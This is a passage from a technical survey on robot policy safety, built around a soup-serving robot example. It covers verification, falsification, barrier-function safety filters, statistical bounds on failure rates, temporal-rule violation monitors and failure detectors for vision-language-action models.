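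For the version with SmolVLA, which drives a simulated wheeled robot indoors, the verifier certified 91.2% of the input space in 45 minutes. Without the run-time check, the robot broke a safety rule in 2.7% of its runs. With the check there were no violations, but the success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. On a real robot, a related policy had no collisions in 18 runs with the check, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. With so few runs, the result with the check is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

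This guarantee is weaker than a proof for the whole control loop. The verifier uses sampling, and in the simulated tests it aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. The 0.5% is a share of possible inputs, and the robot may encounter unsafe inputs more often than that. The rules also cover only one decision at a time, so following them doesn't by itself prove that the robot will avoid collisions. For example, a robot that never drives forward near an obstacle may still collide with a person who walks into its path.

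The method could suit R3 if the soup robot had a reliable sensor for the distance to the owner. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover rules that require understanding the image, such as a rule that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table.

Another option is to check each action instead of the policy. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu et al., 2026) uses a language-model agent to describe all acceptable actions for a task in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The system picks one of these actions and uses exact interval arithmetic to check it against the description before the robot moves. This avoids verifying a huge network, but the check covers only what the description states.

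### Searching for a violation

Falsification needs much less than a proof does. It requires only a simulator or robot that can run the policy, and a way to score each run, such as the robustness value of an STL formula. The search program varies the conditions, runs the policy, and moves towards conditions with lower scores. For R3, it might vary when the owner leans in, how fast, and from which side. If one run comes within 0.34 m of the owner and a slightly later lean reduces this to 0.31 m, the program will try an even later one. Falsification doesn't use the network's internals, so it works for a VLA as well as for a single neuron.

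A violation can be quick to find. In the competition, one benchmark required a small simulated aircraft with 12 state variables to stay within limits on its position and angles. Three tools found a violation in two to seven seconds. JuliaReach started the simulation from the highest allowed value of every variable, and the aircraft broke a limit within 0.7 s of simulated flight. It also computed a reachable set around this run to rule out a false violation caused by rounding errors. If the engineer finds a violation in a kitchen simulator, they should also replay the run on the real robot, because the simulator's physics may be wrong.

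The search can have two stages when the policy relies on a separate perception system. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method for automated cars. It first searches for perception errors that would lead the controller to violate a rule, and then for scenes in which the perception network makes such errors. For the soup robot, the first search might find that overestimating the owner's distance by 0.10 m leads to a violation. The second would look for clothes, postures and lighting that cause an error of that size.

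A search that finds no violation does not prove that the policy is safe. If one starting state in a million leads to a violation, 10,000 random runs have a 99% chance of missing it. A guided search does better when its score falls gradually as runs get closer to the failure. It may do no better than random sampling when the score gives no such gradient, for example if the policy ignores the owner's arm only when the sleeve matches the tablecloth.

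Simulated runs can support a proof if the engineer knows how quickly the score can change as the starting conditions change. For the one-neuron policy, a two-step run from 0.55 m ends with a margin of 0.09 m, and moving the start by 0.05 m changes this margin by at most 0.018 m. This one run therefore covers every start from 0.50 to 0.60 m. Nobody knows such a limit for a VLA, and an estimate from more runs could miss the abrupt changes that cause accidents. The engineer also cannot use the method from the 300 bowls of soup, which bounds the failure rate from the number of clean runs, because a search for failures does not randomly sample the conditions in which the robot will work.

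## Correcting a policy's actions while the robot runs

If engineers cannot prove that a VLA is safe, they can place a safety filter between it and the motors to correct unsafe commands. The shield for the four-legged robot did this with a finite list of conditions, but a filter for R3 has to work with distances and speeds.

The proof concerns only the filter and the equations of motion, so it holds whatever the policy proposes. A large policy is no harder to protect than a small one, and engineers can retrain the policy without repeating the proof. But the filter must receive the true state and have at least one safe command to choose from at every moment, neither of which is easy to ensure in a kitchen.

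### How a barrier limits the closing speed

Let d be the distance in metres from the gripper to the owner, and let h = d − 0.30. The robot obeys R3 as long as h is at least zero. Stopping the gripper only when h reaches zero would be too late, so a control barrier function (CBF) limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h shrinks:

```
rate of change of h ≥ −α·h
```

The gain α is 2 per second in this example. The condition ensures that a margin h that starts positive stays positive, however long the run lasts. The product h·e²ᵗ, where t is the time in seconds, changes at a rate of (rate of change of h + 2h)·e²ᵗ, and the condition keeps the sum in parentheses at zero or above. The product therefore never falls, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e⁻²ᵗ, which is positive whenever h(0) is.

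If the gripper approaches the owner at speed u and the owner approaches the gripper at speed w, then h falls at a rate of u + w. The condition becomes:

```
u ≤ 2(d − 0.30) − w
```

When the owner is sitting still and d is 0.50 m, the cap is 0.40 m/s, so if the policy proposes 0.60 m/s, the filter sends 0.40 m/s. If d shrinks to 0.35 m while the owner stays still, the cap falls to 0.10 m/s. If the owner leans in at 0.50 m/s when d is 0.50 m, the cap becomes −0.10 m/s, so the gripper has to retreat at 0.10 m/s or faster.

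A real command has several components, and the filter looks for the allowed command closest to the proposed one. Write the equations of motion as f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, f the motion that happens anyway and g the effect of the command. The filter then solves this problem at every step:

```
minimise    ‖u − u_policy‖²
subject to  ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x)
```

This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is a squared distance and the constraint is linear in u. Such problems are quick to solve. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured time of 0.356 milliseconds per step for a filter with one constraint. If the policy proposes moving towards the owner at 0.60 m/s and sideways at 0.30 m/s, the filter reduces the speed towards the owner to 0.40 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

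Under the definition in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), h is a CBF only if every state has a command that satisfies the condition. Whether d − 0.30 qualifies depends on what the arm can do. With a gain of 10, the value Hu and colleagues use, the filter would start to slow a gripper moving at 0.60 m/s only when it is 0.36 m from the owner. An arm that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 0.072 m to stop from that speed, so it would stop at 0.288 m and break R3. With a gain of 2, the filter would start to slow the gripper at 0.60 m.

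Errors in the measured state can break the filter's guarantee. If the sensor overstates d by 0.05 m, the filter keeps the measured distance at 0.30 m or more, but the true gap can shrink to 0.25 m. The log would show no violation because it records the measured distance. An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.05 m can restore the guarantee by raising the filter's minimum distance to 0.35 m.

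The owner's speed, w, matters even more. Suppose the filter measures d correctly but leaves out w, the policy keeps pushing forward, and the owner keeps leaning in at 0.50 m/s. The gripper then retreats only once h is negative, and the gap settles towards 0.05 m.

### Switching to a backup controller

A filter can also replace the policy's command altogether. The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, combines a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A decision module normally lets the complex controller run the system, but switches to the simple one before the system reaches a state in which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

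The difficult part is choosing when to switch. Suppose the module decides every 0.1 s, the gripper moves at up to 0.60 m/s, and the backup controller brakes at 2.5 m/s per second. If the owner sits still, the gripper can cover 0.06 m before the next decision and another 0.072 m while braking. The module therefore has to switch once d falls to 0.432 m.

SOTER, a 2019 programming framework for robots, builds this pattern into the software. Its decision module calculates whether the robot could leave the safe set under the unverified controller before the backup can take over. The module returns control to the unverified controller only in a smaller, "safer" region, so that the robot does not switch rapidly between the two controllers at the boundary.

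A value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, covered in the previous section, can supply both the switching rule and the backup. The robot follows the policy while the value is well above zero. When the value approaches zero, the robot switches to the action that keeps it highest. If the model includes the arm's acceleration, the robot switches early enough for the gripper to brake.

Switching to a verified controller interferes with the task more than a barrier does. For example, a controller that stops the arm will keep the soup away from the owner but will not deliver the soup.

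### Filters that learn the hazard from images

R4 has no usable formula for h, because nobody can write down how close the soup is to spilling. Latent safety filters learn such a function from images. Engineers first train an encoder that turns each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a world model that predicts how an action will change that state. People then label recorded images as "failed" or "not failed", and a network learns a margin that is negative for failed images and positive for the others. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates the lowest margin the robot would reach after each action if it acted as safely as possible from then on. It also produces a fallback policy that tries to keep this margin high.

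Earlier filters of this kind switched between the policy and the fallback. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) wanted to correct actions gradually instead, and found two obstacles. The margin network behaved like a classifier, jumping from "fine" to "failed", so most actions looked equally safe until the last moment. The value estimates were also poor for the policy's own actions, because training had mostly covered the fallback's cautious actions. The team penalised steep changes in the margin and trained on a mix of both kinds of action.

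In tests, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets, with 20 runs from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the robot spilled sweets in 62% of the runs and succeeded in 38%. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot failed to lift the bag in 62% of the runs. The gradual filter also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%. It compared 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds.

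These results are encouraging for R4, but they are not a proof. The barrier argument applies to the latent state, and nothing guarantees that the encoder keeps the relevant information or that the world model predicts real sweets correctly. The value function is also an approximation, and Nakamura and colleagues state that these learned parts rule out formal guarantees. A failure must also be visible, so soup running down the far side of the bowl would not count as a spill. The 60 clean runs would bound the spill rate at about 5% if they were a random sample of later use, but the team chose the three starting positions to provoke particular behaviours.

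Filters can also perform much worse. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that take language as an input. On one task, the robot still collided in 44 to 46% of runs with the filter on. On another, where the order of steps mattered, the robot succeeded in 52% of runs when the filter picked the safe action closest to the policy's, compared with 33% when the fallback acted directly. The fallback kept the steps in the right order slightly more often, in 86% of runs compared with 80%.

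### Barrier filters for VLAs

VLAs complicate the barrier approach because they work from images, while h is computed from positions and shapes. Hu and colleagues address this with a filter called AEGIS. A vision-language model (VLM) takes the instruction and an image and identifies the single most critical obstacle. A detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras supply a cloud of points on its surface, and the program fits an ellipsoid around the points. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper, and h is the distance between the two.

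To test AEGIS, its developers built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with household objects near the target or in the arm's path. It has 32 scenes and 1,600 runs. The VLA π0.5 collided in 82.9% of the runs on its own and in 31.1% with AEGIS. With AEGIS, it also completed more tasks (67.5% instead of 57.8%), partly because it no longer knocked objects over in front of the ones it needed. On the longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

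The paper proves that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the VLM names the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. AEGIS does not ensure that these conditions hold. It removes noise by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the point cloud, which could leave the handle of a pan outside the ellipsoid. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to such perception errors, and some to the rest of the arm, which AEGIS does not protect. AEGIS also prevents collisions with only one object, so in the living room it might protect a vase but not the owner.

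AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present KNOWS, a filter that updates the locations of all objects at every step. They found that one attention head in π0.5, a unit that weighs which parts of the input matter, focuses on the object the policy is about to approach. KNOWS treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If the attention head's signal is unclear, KNOWS treats every object as an obstacle.

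KNOWS protects only the gripper, and it needs a segmentation network that tracks every object. The whole filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step. The choice of target is also a weak point for R3, because if the policy attended to the owner's hand while delivering the soup, KNOWS could remove the owner from the list of obstacles.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extends AEGIS to the wrist and forearm, using five ellipsoids instead of one. The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected. The filter follows the hazard by tracking patches of pixels from one image to the next, and assumes that the hazard keeps its height and shape and does not turn much. In six of 624 runs, the VLM named the wrong object, and the filter guarded against that object throughout the run.

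VLPSA, the filter by Wilkinson and colleagues, covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It divides the workspace into small cells and uses laser scanners and cameras to mark the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. The filter uses this function as h for hundreds of points on the arm and the held object, and it enlarges the obstacles to cover the gaps between the points. The guarantee holds only if the sensors miss no obstacle and the object does not slip in the gripper. When the team left out the points on the held object, the collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%.

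The table compares the three newer filters with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO scenes. In each cell, the first number is the share of runs with a collision, and the second is the share completed without a collision. Park and colleagues used a stand-in for AEGIS that received the obstacle's true position at the start. Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the obstacle's correct name.

| Test | No filter | AEGIS or stand-in | Newer filter |
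|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, still obstacles | 76.9% / 18.3% | 27.0% / 54.4% | 8.8% / 52.1% |
| Park and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.3% / 15.8% | 20.8% / 59.4% | 27.4% / 56.8% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76.3% / 21.4% | 70.8% / 25.5% | 26.9% / 55.8% |
| Agarwal, still obstacles | 83.4% / 15.1% | 30.8% / 49.8% | 27.0% / 51.7% |
| Agarwal, moving obstacles | 65.6% / 29.4% | 35.7% / 44.9% | 27.3% / 50.4% |

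The rows are not comparable because each team counts collisions differently. Agarwal, for instance, counts any run in which the hazard moves by more than a millimetre. Within the rows, tracking helps a great deal when obstacles move into the robot's path, as in Park and colleagues' test. It helps less in Agarwal's, where the hazard moves away in half of the conditions. VLPSA has by far the fewest collisions, but it completes no more tasks safely than AEGIS, because the robot more often avoids the obstacle and then fails to finish.

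Better perception alone would not make these results match the proofs. Agarwal also ran the five-ellipsoid filter with the exact shape and position of the hazard, and the robot still collided in 14.4% of runs with stationary obstacles. Some of the remaining causes are probably in the control loop. For example, the filter uses the gripper's command to predict how the forearm will move, but the simulated arm may move differently.

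There is little evidence from real robots. On a small arm, Agarwal recorded contact with the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a trial in which a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way and the robot still completed two tasks without a collision.

### Filtering a whole chunk of actions

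The filters above correct each command as the robot executes it. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works poorly for VLAs, because a VLA plans a chunk of actions together, and correcting them separately can make the arm jitter. The paper's filter adjusts the whole chunk at once. It keeps the corrected chunk close to the policy's original, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring actions, and applies the barrier condition to each predicted state. It assumes that the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle is known.

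The condition is soft, meaning the program may violate it but incurs a penalty. The evidence is one scenario on a real robot. The VLA π0 knocked over a bottle without the filter and steered around it with the filter. The paper reports no collision rates for this scenario.

*LIBERO-Safety* mainly contributes a benchmark of 75 simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. The tasks cover safe grasps, work near people, cluttered tables, hands holding objects in mid-air, and dangerous instructions. The benchmark also tests whether training can make a filter unnecessary. π0.5 collided in 75.7% of runs without extra training and in 60.3% after training on demonstrations without obstacles. At the hardest level of the hand tasks, a version trained on 500 collision-free demonstrations per task collided in 10.0% of runs and succeeded in 51.3%. A conventional motion planner given the true state had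 no collisions and succeeded in 87.0%. Safe demonstrations therefore help a lot, but at this level they do not replace a filter.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) presents a method that intervenes even earlier, while π0.5 is still refining random noise into a trajectory. On SafeLIBERO's Object tasks, 84% of the method's runs were collision-free, compared with 75% for AEGIS, and 86% reached the goal, compared with 80%. The runs took about 306 steps on average, compared with 201. Several of the averages exceed 300 steps, the limit Hu and colleagues set for these tasks, so extra time may explain part of the higher success rate.

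### How filters fail and what the logs show

To diagnose a failure, an engineer needs a log of the proposed and executed commands, the measured speed, the value of h, the age of each sensor reading, and the status of the solver.

Sometimes no command satisfies every constraint. Suppose the owner leans in and R3 requires the gripper to retreat at 0.10 m/s, but a second barrier with the same gain limits the retreat to 0.04 m/s because a shelf is 0.02 m behind the gripper. KNOWS then stops the arm, while Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original command, which could push the gripper forward at 0.60 m/s. Stopping is the better choice here, although it also breaks R3 if the owner keeps leaning in. The log shows an "infeasible" status or, with a soft constraint, a violation term above zero. An assessor should count these steps separately because the proof does not cover them.

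Actuator limits can cause a rule violation even when the solver succeeds every time. When the owner is still and d is 0.35 m, the filter allows the arm to approach at 0.10 m/s. If the owner suddenly leans in at 0.50 m/s, an arm that can change its speed by 2.5 m/s per second needs 0.24 s to start retreating at the same speed, and the gap shrinks to 0.278 m in that time. In the log, the measured speed lags behind the command and h turns negative without any solver error. The engineer can prevent this by building the barrier from a value function that includes the arm's acceleration, but this keeps the gripper farther from the owner.

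Delay has a similar effect. If the gripper is approaching at 0.40 m/s and the owner at 0.50 m/s, a distance reading of 0.50 m that is 0.1 s old means the true distance is 0.41 m. When readings are delayed, the log shows old time stamps, or the same distance over several steps followed by a jump. Agarwal found little difference between updating the hazard's position at every step and once a second, while updating every two seconds lost most of the benefit. But those hazards moved at 0.05 m/s, a tenth of the owner's speed.

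Action chunks cause trouble because the policy cannot adjust for a correction until it produces the next chunk. Suppose a chunk moves the bowl forward at 0.60 m/s for 0.2 s and then lowers it onto the side table. If the filter reduces the speed to 0.40 m/s, the bowl comes down 0.04 m short, perhaps on the edge of the table. In the log, the gap between planned and actual position grows during each chunk.

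Filtering the whole chunk in advance keeps the movements consistent, but it cannot respond to anything that happens before the next chunk. At d = 0.50 m, the gripper may approach a still owner at 0.40 m/s. If the owner starts leaning in just after a check and the next check comes 0.4 s later, the gap shrinks to 0.14 m. VLPSA avoids this by treating the chunk as a path to follow and checking the movement 150 times a second.

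A correction can also lead the robot into situations outside the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues observed arms rise unusually high over an obstacle and then fail to return to the task. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the share of runs that avoided the hazard but did not finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. The log of such a run shows the filter correcting nearly every command while the robot makes no progress.

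Most household tasks require contact, which a collision filter would normally prevent. VLPSA removes the area around the target from its map so the gripper can reach it, and KNOWS exempts the object that the policy is attending to. If the filter wrongly guards the target, the log shows the gripper hovering beside it with the constraint active. The robot may instead touch an object that the filter wrongly exempted, in which case the log shows no correction. A force limit suits necessary contact better than a minimum distance does, and *LIBERO-Safety* includes force limits among its constraints.

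Finally, some hazards have little to do with distance. An engineer can sometimes turn them into geometry, as in *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models for Semantically Safe Dual-Robot Control*, which combines a VLA with a barrier filter to prevent actions such as moving liquids above electronics. This can stop a robot from carrying soup over a laptop, provided that the system recognises both, but it doesn't help if the soup is too hot or the bowl is too full. In these cases the log of a distance filter shows a positive h and no corrections even when the soup spills, so the engineer will learn about the spill only from another source, such as a camera pointed at the bowl or a report from the owner.

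## Estimating how often a policy fails and detecting failures

Neither a proof nor a distance filter can show that the robot keeps the soup in the bowl (R4), so an engineer has to let it carry many bowls and count the spills. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5%, as in the earlier example of 300 clean runs, gives the highest spill rate p that n clean trials allow at 95% confidence:

```
highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
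```

If the robot completes 50 trials without a spill, its true spill rate could still be as high as 5.8%. After 300 such trials, it could be as high as 1.0%. Showing that the robot spills less than once in 1,000 runs takes 2,995 trials without a spill, or about 250 hours of work if each trial takes five minutes, including refilling the bowl.

If the robot does spill, the engineer finds the spill rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many spills or fewer. The table gives the results.

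| Trials | No spills | One spill | Three spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

The engineer will also want to fix the cause of each spill. But a retrained policy is a different policy, so the count has to start again from zero. Deleting a spill from the record because its cause has been fixed would make the bound meaningless.

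### Why stopping early needs a different test

Suppose the engineer wants to show that the spill rate is below 1%, which takes 299 trials without a spill. The robot spills once, so the engineer extends the test to 473 trials, the right number if one spill is allowed. After a second spill, the engineer extends it to 628. Each of these numbers is valid if the engineer chooses it in advance. But a robot that spills in exactly 1% of runs passes this three-stage test 9.3% of the time, not 5%. If the engineer could keep extending the test forever, that robot would be certain to pass eventually.

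A sequential test avoids this problem because it remains valid whenever the engineer stops. A simple version keeps a score that starts at 1. If the engineer hopes the true rate is about 0.2%, she multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99 after each clean run and by 0.002/0.01 after each spill. Each factor is the probability of the result at a rate of 0.2% divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore check the score after every bowl and stop as soon as it reaches 20. This takes 373 clean runs instead of 299, and each spill adds about 200 more.

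Similar tests can compare policies, for example two versions of a VLA. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2026) ranks several policies while limiting the probability of any mistake in the ranking. It runs more trials on pairs that are hard to tell apart, and needs up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier rigorous methods. But a ranking does not bound how often each policy fails, and the best of three policies may still spill one bowl in twenty.

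### Getting more from a few hardware trials

Most robot evaluations have far too few trials to establish the bounds in the table. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that tests of robot arms are often limited to 10 to 60 trials. If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 26% after 10 trials and 4.9% after 60.

One remedy is to record a graded score instead of success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a case in which establishing a difference between policies took 80 trials with yes-or-no results and 18 with a continuous score. For R3, the score could be the smallest distance between the gripper and the owner. Such a score helps compare averages, but an average distance of 0.15 m does not rule out a run in which the gripper touches the owner.

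Another remedy is to combine real trials with simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, which repeats each real trial in simulation and uses the differences to correct the results of a much larger set of simulated trials. Suppose the robot spills in three of 60 real runs and in one of the 60 simulated copies, and 2,000 further simulated runs have a spill rate of 2%. The simulator undercounted spills by two in 60 runs, or 3.3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2% + 3.3% = 5.3%. SureSim also calculates a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in the correction.

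Experiments with this method used a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulated ones gave an interval 0.16 wide for the policy's average score on a scale from 0 to 1. Real trials alone gave an interval 0.187 wide, so adding simulation was equivalent to needing over 25% fewer hardware trials. For the VLA π0, the reduction was over 20% when real and simulated results were moderately correlated. Simulation did not help for a set of starting positions where the correlation was close to zero.

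SureSim is less useful for rare failures. Suppose 60 paired runs contain no real or simulated spills. The real robot might still spill in conditions where the simulator predicts a clean run, and the rate of such mismatches could be as high as 4.9% even though none appeared in the 60 pairs. The 60 real runs alone give the same bound on the spill rate, so a million extra simulated runs would not lower it.

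World models that generate video avoid the work of building a simulator by hand, and their estimates can be close to reality on average. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the success rates a world model predicted for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. But world models can also show a failed grasp as a success. *DreamTrue* (2026) presents a training method that reduces this mistake, which cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Even the lower figure is several times the spill rate the engineer wants to measure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that a model can match a policy's success rate without reproducing how the policy fails or the conditions in which it starts to fail.

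### Matching the trials to later use

All of these bounds assume that the robot will work in the same mix of conditions as in the trials. Suppose it spills in 0.2% of runs on a smooth floor and in 5% of runs over the edge of a rug. If one trial in ten includes a rug, the overall spill rate is 0.68%. In a home where half the runs cross a rug, the same policy has an overall spill rate of 2.6%.

An engineer should therefore describe the conditions the robot is expected to face, such as floors, bowls, fill levels and lighting, before the trials begin, and draw the conditions for each trial at random from that description. Running all 300 trials in one afternoon with the same bowl would mostly show how the robot handles that bowl. The engineer also needs a reliable way to detect spills, such as weighing the bowl before and after each run. If the check misses half of the spills, a true spill rate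 of 2% will look like about 1%.

### Counting violations with temporal rules

Trials can also measure how often a policy breaks rules about order and time, if a program checks the whole run and not just the final state. *SafeManip*, the benchmark whose rule templates appeared earlier, does this for seven policies. It tests all seven on 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO and five of them on 50 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, with 50 rollouts per policy on each task.

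One of the LTLf rules is that once the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot releases it:

`G (grasped → (stable_grasp U released))`

*SafeManip* turns each rule into a monitor like the one for R1. A monitor that stays in its "broken" state cannot count a second violation, so each rule also has a recovery condition, and the monitor restarts when the run meets it. This also lets the monitor measure how long each violation lasts.

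The main measure is the number of violations per triggering event, meaning an event that makes a rule apply. For the grasp rule, the event is the start of a grasp. If one robot drops five objects in 100 grasps and another drops two in 20, the second has fewer drops but twice the rate (10% versus 5%). A robot that never picks anything up has no drops, but it also has no triggering events, so its rate is undefined.

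On LIBERO, policies that completed more tasks had fewer violations per event, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365, the correlation was +0.66, so more successful policies tended to have more violations. But the RoboCasa365 result is not statistically significant, because with only five policies a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The result is a good reason not to treat task success as a measure of safety, but it does not show that more successful policies are less safe.

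Violations in successful runs are stronger evidence that task success differs from safety. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per event, but every policy also broke rules in runs that reached the goal. For plating and serving tasks on RoboCasa365, the rate was about 0.10 violations per event in successful runs and 0.06 across all runs. Counting only completed deliveries would miss these violations.

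Longer tasks were also riskier. On RoboCasa365, 12% of runs on the simplest tasks broke at least one rule, compared with 60% on the longest. Part of this increase is because longer tasks give the robot more opportunities to break a rule, but the violation rate per event also rose, from about 0.03 to 0.075.

The monitors seem fairly reliable in simulation. On recordings of people operating the robots, they reported 81 violations, and a human reviewer confirmed all of them, which is good evidence that false alarms are rare. The reviewer also agreed with 19 verdicts that a rule had been obeyed, but 19 checks give little information about how many violations the monitors miss.

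The monitors read the exact positions of objects and every point of contact from the simulator. A real robot has to estimate these from cameras and force sensors, and *SafeManip* does not measure how much that would reduce accuracy. For R4, the equivalent data would be the position of all the soup.

### Raising an alarm before a failure

Failure detectors are meant to warn the owner when the current run is about to go wrong, which a spill rate cannot do. *SAFE* (2025) attaches a small network to a VLA and feeds it the VLA's internal features, which are lists of numbers the VLA computes while choosing an action. In plots of these features, failing runs of one VLA fell into the same region even when the tasks were different. The network turns the features into a failure score at each step, and the robot can stop or ask for help when the score crosses a threshold.

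In simulated tests on tasks that were not in the detector's training data, the best version of *SAFE* gave a failed run a higher peak score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. But on this measure, an alarm that sounds after the failure counts as much as one that sounds early enough to prevent it.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, instead measured how often an alarm came no later than the failure. They used the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark the moment in each video when the decisive mistake became apparent. They tested their own detector, VLA-TuG, and several others at false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. The table gives the average share of failures that VLA-TuG and a version of *SAFE* detected in time over that range.

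| Test | VLA-TuG | *SAFE* |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| Simulation, new type of skill | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| Real robot, new task | 25.8% | 25.1% |

On a new task with a real robot, both detectors missed about three quarters of failures or caught them too late. The real-robot figures are noisy because each test had only 12 to 14 successful runs for setting the threshold.

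These rates do not measure how much warning the robot gets. An alarm counts as timely even if it comes at the moment of failure, and in the main simulated tests the detector produced a new score only every 0.4 seconds. *SAFE* gives detection times as a fraction of the run's length and reports that alarms can come before the point where a person would have stepped in. For the soup robot, the alarm would have to come at least 0.2 seconds before the spill, because a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s needs that long to brake at 2.5 m/s², and braking that hard might itself spill the soup.

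Researchers disagree about how to label the training data. *SAFE* labels every step of a failed run as a failure. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *FailureSpot* that this leads to alarms that are too early or too late, because the robot often behaves normally at first. They label only the steps after the robot has clearly gone off course. Podolinsky and colleagues instead label all steps up to the failure and leave out the rest. They argue that a detector trained on what happens after a mistake learns to recognise mistakes rather than predict them. In their simulated tests on the largest benchmark, the other labelling methods they tried lowered timely detection by 24 to 50% on average. The best choice probably depends on whether the detector is meant to locate the start of a failure, as Ma and colleagues intend, or to give a warning before it, as a robot carrying soup would need.

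### Setting the alarm threshold

Most detectors set the threshold with conformal prediction, as KnowNo does. For failure detection, the calibration examples are successful runs, each scored by its highest failure score, and the threshold is set to keep the false-alarm rate within a chosen target. With few runs, the threshold can depend on a single one. For a 5% target and 20 calibration runs, it is the highest of the 20 scores. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) used 20 runs and found that one unusual run could raise the threshold so much that the detector missed many failures.

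A detector that never raises an alarm would meet any limit on false alarms. The limit also holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes for its own detector.

Podolinsky and colleagues therefore calibrate the alarm threshold to meet both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of timely detection. For each possible threshold, their method counts false alarms among the successful runs and missed or late alarms among the failed ones, then applies binomial tests much like the one for spills. If no threshold passes both tests, the method returns none. The table compares this joint method with two conformal methods. All were set to allow false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs, and the joint method also had to detect at least 35% of failures in time. Each cell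 gives the false-alarm rate, followed by the rate of timely detection.

| Calibration | Tests with a threshold | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant threshold | 14 of 14 | 19.2% / 72.9% | 37.2% / 61.8% |
| Conformal, threshold varies over time | 14 of 14 | 18.0% / 54.4% | 30.7% / 47.0% |
| Joint calibration | 7 of 14 | 10.4% / 58.1% | 15.5% / 37.0% |

On new tasks, the conformal methods raised far more false alarms than the engineer had allowed. The joint method's false-alarm rate averaged below 20%, but its figures come only from the seven tests in which it found a threshold. In the other seven, the engineer would learn before release that the detector could not meet the targets. The guarantee covers only familiar tasks, and on new ones the detector met the false-alarm target in five of the seven tests with a threshold and the detection target in four.

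As with language-model judges, most alarms may be false when failures are rare. More than half of the runs in these simulated tests failed, so meeting both targets meant at least 71% of alarms were correct. If the soup robot fails in 1% of its runs, meeting the same targets guarantees only that at least 1.7% of alarms are correct. At three bowls a day, the owner could get a false alarm roughly every other day.

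These detectors also learn to predict whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether it will break a safety rule. In their training data, a successful run is labeled normal throughout, even if the gripper came within 0.10 m of the owner's face. Results from *SafeManip* suggest that such runs are common. An engineer who wants an alarm for R3 or R4 would have to label the training runs by those rules.

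### Training a policy to be safer

Making a policy better at its tasks does not necessarily make it safer. *SafeManip* compares three versions of the VLA GR00T N1.5 with different training data. Task success rose from 17.8% for the weakest version to 54.7% for the strongest, but violations per event stayed at about 0.05. The stronger versions held objects more steadily but missed the container more often when transferring food and liquids, which would be a problem for R4.

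Adding safety instructions to the prompt did not help much either. In a small experiment with one VLA, a long list of these instructions reduced the share of runs with a violation from 71.8% to 65.1%, but task success fell from 43.9% to 6.9%.

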